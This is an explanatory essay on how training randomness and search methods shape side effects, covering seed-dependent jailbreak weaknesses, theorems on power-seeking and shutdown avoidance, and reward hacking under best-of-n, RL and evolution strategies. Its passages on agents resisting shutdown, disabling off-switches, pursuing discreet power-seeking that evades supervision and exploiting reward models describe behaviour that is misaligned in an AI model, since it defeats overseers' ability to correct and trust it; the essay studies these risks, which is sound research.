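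The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a model of an epidemic. In the early stages, infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. Early data are enough to estimate this growth rate, but not β and D separately. A growth rate of 0.2 a day fits a β of 0.3 and a D of 10 days as well as it fits a β of 0.6 and a D of 2.5 days. Yet the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% under the first pair of values and about 6% under the second. They fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the forecast depended on the value of D at which the search began.

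They then tested large neural networks, training 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 with different seeds, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier trained on more data. The BiT copies shared a pre-trained starting point and differed only in the last stage of training. The table gives the average accuracy on several tests, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

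| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much in their accuracy on pixelated images as on standard images, and a copy's accuracy on standard images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. But every copy did badly on pixelated images, and the average fall from 75.9% to 19.7% is much larger than the differences between copies, so the random seed explains only a small part of the failure.

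The seed had a larger relative effect in a study of gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether two sentences had similar meanings. All 100 models did about equally well on the task. To test whether the models associated occupations with gender, the researchers compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a man is walking" and "a woman is walking". Every model's associations correlated positively with the actual share of women in each occupation, but the strength of this side effect depended on the seed, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7.

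Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease differed more in accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions also differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall, but this looked like more than chance for only one type.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) attribute underspecification to finite data, because far more models fit a limited sample than make the best possible predictions beyond it. They distinguish this from optimisation error, which arises when training stops before it reaches the best score on the sample. In the nail factory example, the tied plans correspond to underspecification, and the manager who had time for only one change corresponds to optimisation error.

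### Repeated training of language models

Separate training runs of a language model can score almost equally on the training objective. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five runs of a 300-million-parameter model with different initial weights, five with the data in different orders, and five with both varied. When both varied, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.008. A difference of this size changes the probability that the model gives to a typical correct word, or piece of a word, by less than 1%. Varying only one of the two produced almost as much variation.

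Models that tie in this way can still have different weaknesses. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, studied which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training) worked on which models. They used 25 sets of pretraining data and three one-billion-parameter models pretrained on each set with different seeds. They gave every model the same safety training twice, again with different seeds, producing 150 models. They then collected 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse.

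They compared pairs of models by correlating these rates across the prompts, correcting for sampling noise. Two models from the same pretraining run had an average correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the pretraining seed differed, and only slightly further, to 0.779, when the data differed as well. The gap between shared and separate pretraining runs appeared with all 25 sets of data, and in smaller models too.

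The data had more influence on how often models failed overall. Chang and colleagues estimate that the choice of data accounted for 49% of the variation in the overall failure rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the safety-training seed for 19%, though these figures are quite uncertain. A proxy and its data can therefore affect how common a weakness is, while the course of training determines where it appears. Separate runs still had a lot in common, as the correlation of 0.811 shows.

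Even the same seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same initial weights and data order. The two new models and the original were barely more similar to one another than models trained with different seeds. The two repeats differed only in tiny variations in how the processors carried out the calculations, which were enough to change the result of training.

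How far runs diverge also depends on the stage of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models' next-word predictions using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Models with different seeds began with similar, nearly uniform predictions, then quickly converged, sharply diverged, and slowly converged again. This last convergence was faster in larger models and never happened in smaller ones. Predictions also converged more reliably for common words than for rare ones, probably because common words contribute more to the training loss, so the loss constrains their predictions more tightly.

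Some other aspects of training are more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 pretraining runs to an existing five, across five model sizes of up to 410 million parameters. Training dynamics were highly consistent across sizes and seeds, apart from some outlier runs.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found little effect of the search process on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations too. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps, looking for one that learned the narrow task at least as well but did less damage elsewhere. The apparent advantages of some schedules shrank as they used more test questions, and no schedule was meaningfully better.

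This result is compatible with Chang and colleagues' findings. Zhang and colleagues' runs with different schedules all started from the same trained model, and models from the same pretraining run also had nearly identical weaknesses after safety training with different seeds. A shared starting point may limit how much the results of later training differ, but it doesn't always, since D'Amour and colleagues found differences between image models that started from the same pre-trained model.

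Differences between runs can also make it hard to tell what changing the proxy did. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, using three seeds for each. On a behavioural measure called the dependence gap, the models trained for accuracy scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so even the sign varied between runs. The models trained for faithfulness scored between +0.063 and +0.110. The averages for the two rewards differ by about 0.06, but the three accuracy runs span 0.18. With only one run per reward, either reward could have appeared to produce the higher score.

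*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar problem. When the same fine-tuning was repeated with new seeds, scores varied between runs about twice as much as the sampling variation that error bars usually show. The paper had been comparing training methods as if each would score the same when repeated. Researchers therefore need several runs with the old proxy and several with the new one to find out whether the new proxy has changed an unmeasured attribute.

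## Side effects that many search methods share

Models trained in the same way can end up with different weaknesses, but some side effects may appear in every run because they help with almost any objective. A nail factory needs steel and has to stay open whether its bonus depends on the number of nails or on their total weight, so its manager can do better by hoarding steel and lobbying against closure. This holds whether the manager draws up plans at random or makes small adjustments.

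A few intermediate goals, such as survival and gathering resources, help to achieve almost any final goal, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". If a robot's proxy counts only cups of coffee, people's ability to switch the robot off is an unmeasured attribute, and losing it is a side effect. If convergence is strong enough, any competent optimiser will produce such side effects, so the choice of search process will make little difference to them.

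### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalises part of this argument as theorems. It studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states, and its current state and action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy collects as much reward over time as possible.

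Turner's essay *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a small example. An agent can either take candy or wait, and if it waits, it can then choose chocolate or a hug. It stays forever in whichever of these three final states it reaches. Suppose the agent maximises its long-run average reward, and the three states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Candy is best in two of the six possible orders, and the agent must wait to reach the best state in the other four. Waiting is therefore optimal for two thirds of these reward functions.

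Waiting also gives the agent more of what Turner and colleagues call power. This is roughly the average reward, over many reward functions, that an agent can get from a state by acting optimally. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has taken candy gets 1/2 on average. An agent that can still choose between chocolate and a hug gets 2/3 on average, because it can pick the higher of two such numbers.

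The general theorem uses a symmetry condition. The larger branch must contain a copy of the smaller one, which means that swapping some pairs of states turns every long-run outcome of the smaller branch into an outcome of the larger. These outcomes must also share no states with any others open to the agent. In the example, swapping candy with chocolate is enough, and the proof is a count:

1. Take any reward function that makes candy the best final state.
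2. Swap the rewards for candy and chocolate. Chocolate is now the best, so the agent should wait.
3. A second swap would restore the original rewards, so two different reward functions never turn into the same one.
4. Every reward function that favours candy therefore has its own partner that favours waiting.

For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements therefore favour the larger branch as favour the smaller one. This holds even when the rewards aren't random.

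Models of a task often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could settle in several other states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Keeping options open can also have welcome side effects. Turner and colleagues expect that most optimal policies for a robot crossing a room with a vase would not break the vase immediately, because breaking it would remove options.

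The result depends on the environment and on how much the agent values the future. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares the reward for candy with the reward for the waiting state itself, so neither has an advantage. Choices that the agent can easily reverse also matter little. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can reach each other in one step, their power is almost equal for a patient agent.

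Whether an action is useful for many goals also depends on what other actions are available. Turner's essay points out that driving to the nearest airport is a good start for a trip to most places on Earth, but not for someone whose private jet can fly from anywhere. It also describes an environment where a dead end is optimal for about 91% of reward functions drawn from a particular distribution, even though the other path leads to a further choice. An action that gives more power is therefore not always optimal for more reward functions.

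### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Real search processes rarely find optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition. In its example, a simplified game of Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player if he goes left, but if he goes right he can end the game with a cherry or an apple.

A decision rule takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability of each outcome. The rule is retargetable from death to survival if one fixed rearrangement turns every parameter that makes death more likely than survival into one that makes survival more likely than death.

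Some rules are retargetable in several ways. Suppose that in Pac-Man death is worth 10, the cherry 5 and the apple 0, and the player chooses the best outcome. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes the player choose survival, and so does swapping those of death and the apple. If n rearrangements each reverse the choice, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then every parameter that leads to death has n partners of its own that lead to survival, so at least n times as many parameters lead to survival as to death. In this example n is 2, and four of the six possible utility functions lead to survival.

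The table shows the chance of survival under several rules that the theorem covers. Each column describes two of the six utility functions.

| Decision rule | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Choose the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Draw two outcomes at random and keep the better (best-of-2) | 44% | 67% | 89% |
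| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Choose with probability proportional to e raised to the outcome's value | 0.7% | 99.3% | Over 99.9% |
| Choose at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Every row averages two thirds because these rules depend only on the values of the outcomes. When each outcome has each value equally often, a rule chooses all three outcomes equally often, and two of the three involve survival. An appendix to *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* shows the same tendency for any rule whose choices depend only on expected utilities, including quantilisation, which picks at random from a top fraction of the options. The main paper also covers a simple learning algorithm that tries different actions, estimates their rewards and then takes the action with the highest estimate.

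A rule that always takes the same action is not retargetable, and neither is a learning algorithm that can't reach the larger set of outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the rewards for items can't make it leave. A better algorithm might stay in the first room because the key there gives more reward than a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would make it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to be more retargetable in general.

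The result also depends on what the rule chooses between. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless he climbs down a ladder. A rule that is retargetable over final outcomes tends to choose the ladder, because survival leads to more outcomes. If the rule is retargetable only over first moves, it tends to choose one of the four moves that lead to his death.

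The rules in the table assume that the agent can bring about whichever outcome it picks. Even the random rule does, and Turner and Tadepalli compare it to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. Much of a search process consists of finding out how to reach an outcome. Local search also depends on where the outcomes lie, not only on their values, so the theorem about expected utility doesn't automatically cover it.

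These theorems also don't establish that the search process hardly matters, because they count objectives, whereas a designer usually has one proxy. Two rules can share a tendency across objectives and still produce different side effects for a given objective. The first two rules in the table both favour survival for four of the six utility functions, but they make the same choice for only two of them. Less artificial rules can differ too. When death is worth 5, choosing the best outcome always leads to survival, while accepting anything worth at least 3 leads to survival only half the time.

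### Whether the count predicts behaviour

Turner and colleagues noted that some rearrangements of a reward function are more likely than others in practice, since designers try to specify good rewards. They thought it might still be hard to find a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. In a doctoral thesis, Turner (2022) went further and concluded that an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction, because most possible goals conflict with ours.

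Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Thorstad imagines a person who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber, and adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but the existence of these rearrangements doesn't make the person more likely to commit a crime. Counting them would be a good guide to behaviour only if upbringing, or training in the case of an AI system, assigned values to outcomes more or less at random.

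Another of Thorstad's objections concerns how we divide the world into outcomes. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, most reward functions favour going there. Either this prediction is right, and designers have an easy way to make agents retire, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and value them similarly. In the second case, the number of states is also a poor guide to whether an agent would avoid shutdown.

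The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If a death could lead to any of eight slightly different "game over" screens, eight of the ten final states would involve death, and a rule that chose the best outcome would favour death for 80% of the ways to assign ten different values. The theorem would still hold, but it would predict the opposite behaviour, even though the game would be the same to any player.

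In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to account for training. They define the set of goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training and assume that the agent learns one of them. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent will probably avoid shutdown if given the choice in a new situation. This improves on counting every conceivable goal, but training may still favour some goals in the set over others.

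Training could also select for power-seeking directly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that power often helps an agent achieve results that earn reward. If trainers penalise the power-seeking they notice, they may end up rewarding discreet forms of it. This argument relies on training tasks in which extra power is useful and on supervision that misses some ways of getting it, rather than on counting goals.

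Turner later became a sharp critic of this line of work. In May 2023, Turner added a note to the essay with the candy example, calling the essay correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) explains that reward in modern reinforcement learning controls how strongly each experience changes the network, so the trained system need not have reward as its goal.

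The 2024 essay also gives an example in which counting functions leads to the wrong prediction. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 addition problems out of 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Almost none of the functions that fit those 992 answers add other numbers correctly, yet the trained network did well on problems it had not seen. Training had therefore favoured a tiny minority of those functions. The essay mainly criticises a different argument, about AI systems that scheme against their designers, but it also dismisses Turner's two papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments.

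Turner and Tadepalli had partly anticipated the point about reward, speculating that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable agent, which would make the whole training process retargetable. Turner has also suggested that the theorems remain informative about agents that plan with an internal utility function. How far they apply to a particular AI system then depends on whether it plans this way and on which goals its training tends to produce.

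Philosophers have examined instrumental convergence without relying on reinforcement learning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) criticises the earlier theorems for assuming that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards and for assuming a good deal about the decisions they face. It still defends the claim that power is a convergent goal, and argues that the claim is more likely to predict behaviour when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, found that even randomly selected desires bias a rational agent towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes part of this, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*,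 argues that the debate needs a clearer account of what it means to promote a goal.

### How much power a task requires

A tendency to keep options open can be mild or extreme. Thorstad observes that money helps with many of a person's goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it because they also care about other things. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal policies would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they acknowledged that they had no formal account of when power-seeking disempowers others. Thorstad also reports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

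The theorems therefore support only limited robustness. If an agent can reach all the relevant outcomes and chooses among them by value, and more of them lie on one branch, then most rearrangements of its objective favour that branch under many different decision rules. A designer with a single proxy can draw a firmer conclusion when every high-scoring outcome has the same side effect.

Suppose the nail factory can buy extra steel, and no nail can weigh less than a gram. Any plan that produces two million nails a month then uses at least 2,000 kilograms of steel, twice the original supply, whether the manager found the plan by random trial or by small adjustments. But the factory could meet a target of 200,000 nails with 200 kilograms of steel for small nails, 1,000 for medium or 4,000 for large. With this lower target, the search process again helps to determine how much steel the factory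 takes from other users.

The coffee robot is similar. It has to keep running until it delivers the cup, so every successful search will find a plan that keeps it running until then. But if nobody intends to switch it off, it can deliver the coffee without disabling the switch. If nine tenths of the plans that work disable the switch, random sampling among them will usually find one of those, while local search from a plan that leaves the switch alone may never reach one.

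## Selection, reinforcement learning and evolution against the same reward

Engineers can use language models to test how much the search process matters, because they can pursue the same reward in several ways. The reward often comes from a reward model, a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new answers. This score is a proxy for the true objective, which is the real quality of the answers.

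The simplest method is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely. PPO and GRPO are two common algorithms. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

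Evolution strategies also change the weights, but by trial and error on whole models. The algorithm makes a few dozen copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' answers. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in the rest. Prompt optimisation revises the instructions, examples or notes that the model reads before each task, and keeps the revisions that raise the score, without changing the weights.

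### A rare exploit

Suppose a model gives a good answer with probability 0.5, a bad one with probability 0.499 and an exploit with probability 0.001. The exploit is a worthless answer, but the reward model gives it a score of 2, compared with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one.

Best-of-n returns an exploit whenever at least one of the n candidates is an exploit. The probability of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1.6% for best-of-16 and 63% for best-of-1,000.

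Reinforcement learning often maximises the score minus a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence between the new distribution of answers and the original one. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, weighted by the new probabilities. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The best possible policy gives each answer its original probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1, so a smaller β means more optimisation pressure.

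| Search | Good answer | Exploit | Average score | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reweighting with β = 1 | 72.9% | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Best-of-16 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1.02 | 0.71 |
| Reweighting with β = 0.3 | 91.6% | 5.1% | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 1.63 | 3.96 |
| Reweighting with β = 0.1 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.98 | 6.66 |

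Best-of-16 and reweighting with β = 0.3 reach the same average score and move about equally far from the original model, but the exploit is three times as common under reweighting. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, whereas reweighting also uses the gaps between them. If the exploit scored 1.1 instead of 2, best-of-1,000 would still return it 63% of the time, but reweighting with β = 0.1 would produce it only 0.5% of the time.

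Reweighting describes the result of training that finds the best policy. A real learner can directly reinforce only the answers it has sampled. If it samples just 200 answers from the original model, it has an 18% chance of finding the exploit. Otherwise it gets no direct signal that the exploit earns a high reward, although reinforcing similar answers could still make the exploit more common. Once the learner has sampled and reinforced the exploit, it will probably sample it more often and so have more chances to reinforce it.

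### The distance that best-of-n moves

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model is log n − (n − 1)/n. If no two answers have the same score, we can describe each answer by its rank u, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Ranks in the original model are spread evenly, while the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density over winners. Since log u averages −1/n over winners, the KL divergence is log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

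When answers can tie, the formula is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) examines this in detail. For best-of-16, the formula gives 1.84 nats, but the true figure in the example is 0.71, because choosing between equally good answers doesn't change the distribution.

In best-of-n sampling, the distance grows slowly with the number of candidates, n. OpenAI reported that, on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates per question to reach the same distance.

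### The curves from 2022

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive because each measurement requires many new judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning with PPO, and treated the gold model's scores as the true objective.

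In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted coefficients, the curves are:

- for best-of-n, gold score = d(a − b·d)
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between methods and proxies. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and declines more gradually, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite.

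Larger proxy models had a smaller b, so they withstood more optimisation. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, probably because its gold score started higher, but the score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Gao and colleagues also found that KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare how much different methods have optimised. Reinforcement learning diverged much further than best-of-n for a given improvement or decline in the gold score. An update can change a model's behaviour in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, which increases the divergence without adding optimisation. Conversely, a well-targeted update can alter behaviour considerably while adding little divergence.

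The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score than they did on the KL curves. At first, reinforcement learning had to raise the proxy score further than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score later peaked at a higher level. The choice of search process therefore affected the gold score even at equal proxy scores, though by much less than the KL curves suggest. The gold model gives only a single number, so the experiment can't show whether the two methods damaged the same attributes. It also doesn't measure any gap between the gold model and real people.

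### What later work changed

Later research tested whether these curves depend on a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train a language model on people's preferences without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the true objective and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

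Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped but had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one by combining two limits. Suppose the true value of the original model's answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Shifting the whole distribution up by δ requires a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so a divergence of K nats allows a gain of σ√(2K). They proved that no policy can gain more at the same divergence, whatever method produces it. Doubling the gain therefore takes at least four times the KL divergence.

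The data impose a second limit, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. If a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given question, the gain can't exceed σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). Beyond a distance of roughly log(pM) nats, a policy has little more to gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Multiplying the number of comparisons by 500 extends that distance by only about 6 nats.

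Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gain grew in line with the square root of log M, both for best-of-n and for reweighting by exp(score/β). With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, the formula explained about 99% of the variation under either method. But the reweighting used a fixed pool of 8,192 answers per question from the original model. This is an idealised form of reinforcement learning, without the wasted movement and limited exploration of real training, so the result doesn't contradict the difference Gao and colleagues observed between methods.

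True value under best-of-n also does not always rise and then fall as n grows. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model by the average true value of answers at each rank of the proxy score. As n grows, best-of-n depends increasingly on the top ranks. With 64 candidates, the selected answer comes from the top 1% of answers almost half the time. The average true value of the selected answer can fall as n grows only if, somewhere in the ranking, answers with higher proxy scores have lower average true value.

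What happens at the top depends on the proxy's errors. If the score is the true value plus independent noise, and the true value has an upper and lower limit, the outcomes are:

- With normal noise, more candidates never reduce the expected true value.
- With Laplace noise, which produces large errors more often, the true value levels off below its maximum.
- With heavy-tailed noise, in which enormous errors are more common still, the true value eventually returns to the original model's average.

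If the noise is normally distributed but largest for bad answers, best-of-n can do worse than choosing at random. In simulations of this case, adding candidates eventually reduced true value even when the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83%. Gui and colleagues proved that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until n approaches 1/δ, which is 1,000 for the exploit in the table. In answers from several real language models, they found few failures, all in code generation. Across these answers, the proxy's overall ranking accuracy predicted where a cap on n would help about as well as a measure of its top ranks did. With only 32 answers per question, they could not rule out a defect that appears once in a thousand answers.

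Training against reward models still leads to overoptimisation in 2026. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. When they used the reward model alone, its score rose continuously, but results on external benchmarks eventually declined. Habits that earned higher scores spread to most responses and to the trained models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score. According to Baldo and colleagues, verifiable rewards, such as automatic checks of whether an answer is correct, allow optimisation to continue for much longer.

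### Best-of-n on robots

The kind of error in a proxy also affects which attributes suffer. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking in a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. At regular intervals, the model proposed up to 75 short movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring movement.

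The researchers kept the robot model fixed and added errors only to the simulator that scored the movements. One version placed objects about 10 centimetres from their true positions along each axis. Two others made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands.

Across all 60 tasks, extra candidates helped on average. With an accurate simulator, going from one candidate to 75 raised the share of tasks the robot completed safely from 43.8% to 49.8% and cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. With the faulty simulators, safe completion still rose to 47.0%, but violations fell only to 9.1%.

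Results on some individual tasks got worse as the number of candidates grew. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the simulator misjudged positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, with no violations. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulated arm was too weak, it completed the task every time, but violations rose from 40% of runs with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. Both tasks used the same search method and proxy weights, but the first simulator error led to incomplete tasks and the second to safety violations. Khattar and colleagues picked these tasks because they show reward hacking clearly, and ran each only ten times per setting, so the soda result is a fall from five successes to one.

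A separate analysis of 40 of the tasks covered only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. When object positions were noisy, the best-scoring of these movements was actually unsafe at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Both counts come from the same saved candidates, so the increase came from choosing among more options. A filter that relies on the same faulty predictions can't remove these unsafe movements.

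### Evolution and a reward for short answers

Best-of-n leaves a model's weights unchanged, while GRPO and evolution strategies both change them. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025; ICML 2026) compared the latter two on a reward that measured only length. Each question had a short correct answer, such as "Paris" for the capital of France, and the reward was minus the difference in length between the model's answer and this one. The reward did not measure whether the model's answer was correct or even used real words.

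They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on two questions, then tested it on eight others. Each training run lasted 1,000 iterations, and they ran each setting four times. The table gives the average reward and KL divergence on the test questions, with standard deviations across runs. A reward of 1 means a perfect match in length, and 0.9 means answers missed the intended length by about 200 characters on average.

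| Method | KL penalty β | Reward | KL divergence | Hacking observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| Evolution, noise 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| Evolution, noise 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

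GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when it had little or no KL penalty. Evolution never did, although it had no KL penalty and reached similar or higher rewards. It also stayed closer to the original model at similar rewards and gave more consistent results.

The rows without a penalty provide the cleanest comparison because there both methods optimised exactly the same objective, though perhaps not equally hard. All the GRPO results in the table used a learning rate (step size) of 5 millionths, the highest that Qiu and colleagues tried. At 2 or 3 millionths, GRPO barely changed the model's rewards. At 4 millionths with a small penalty or none, rewards improved but stayed below those from evolution. GRPO might have found sensible short answers if it had taken smaller steps for longer.

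A moderate penalty also removed most of the difference in outcome. With β at 0.0167, GRPO earned nearly the same reward as the best evolution runs without hacking it, so the comparison doesn't show that GRPO has to hack a length reward. Evolution still has the advantage of not needing a penalty, since the right one probably varies between tasks and takes extra work to find.

Qiu and colleagues left models that had hacked the reward out of the KL figures, so the first two rows understate how badly GRPO could go wrong. This exclusion and the large variation between only four runs may partly explain why a higher penalty didn't reduce the average KL divergence. They also kept only settings with an average reward above 0.85, which leaves out more cautious versions of both methods.

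Qiu and colleagues suggest that evolution resists hacking because it optimises the average reward of a neighbourhood of models. An invented example with a single weight shows how this could work. Suppose nonsense earns a reward of 10, but only if the weight is within 0.05 of one value. A sensible solution earns 9 if the weight is within 2.5 of another value, and all other settings earn nothing. Evolution tests copies of the model made by adding noise to the weight. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, copies centred on the nonsense solution earn an average of 0.4, and copies centred on the sensible one earn 8.9. Evolution therefore favours the sensible solution, although its highest reward is lower.

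This is the earlier contrast between wide and narrow peaks, but in the space of weights instead of answers. Favouring wide peaks protects the designer only if exploits are more fragile than good behaviour when the weights change. A simple habit, such as answering every question with one symbol, might survive the noise. Qiu and colleagues also suggest that GRPO has more chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward because it adds randomness at every word or piece of a word. They had no direct evidence for their broader hypothesis that noise in the weights smooths out an uneven reward.

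Evolution may also have side effects that a test of short answers misses. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target, and tracked its performance on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of earlier abilities. Under evolution, Countdown scores levelled off after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag scores kept falling, to about 10% below their best. HellaSwag scores stayed stable under GRPO.

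Much of this damage came after the proxy had stopped improving. GRPO left about 95% of the weights almost unchanged, while evolution altered most of them, and its total change after 500 iterations was about a thousand times larger. If a change in the weights doesn't affect the Countdown reward, optimising that reward would not correct the damage the change causes elsewhere.

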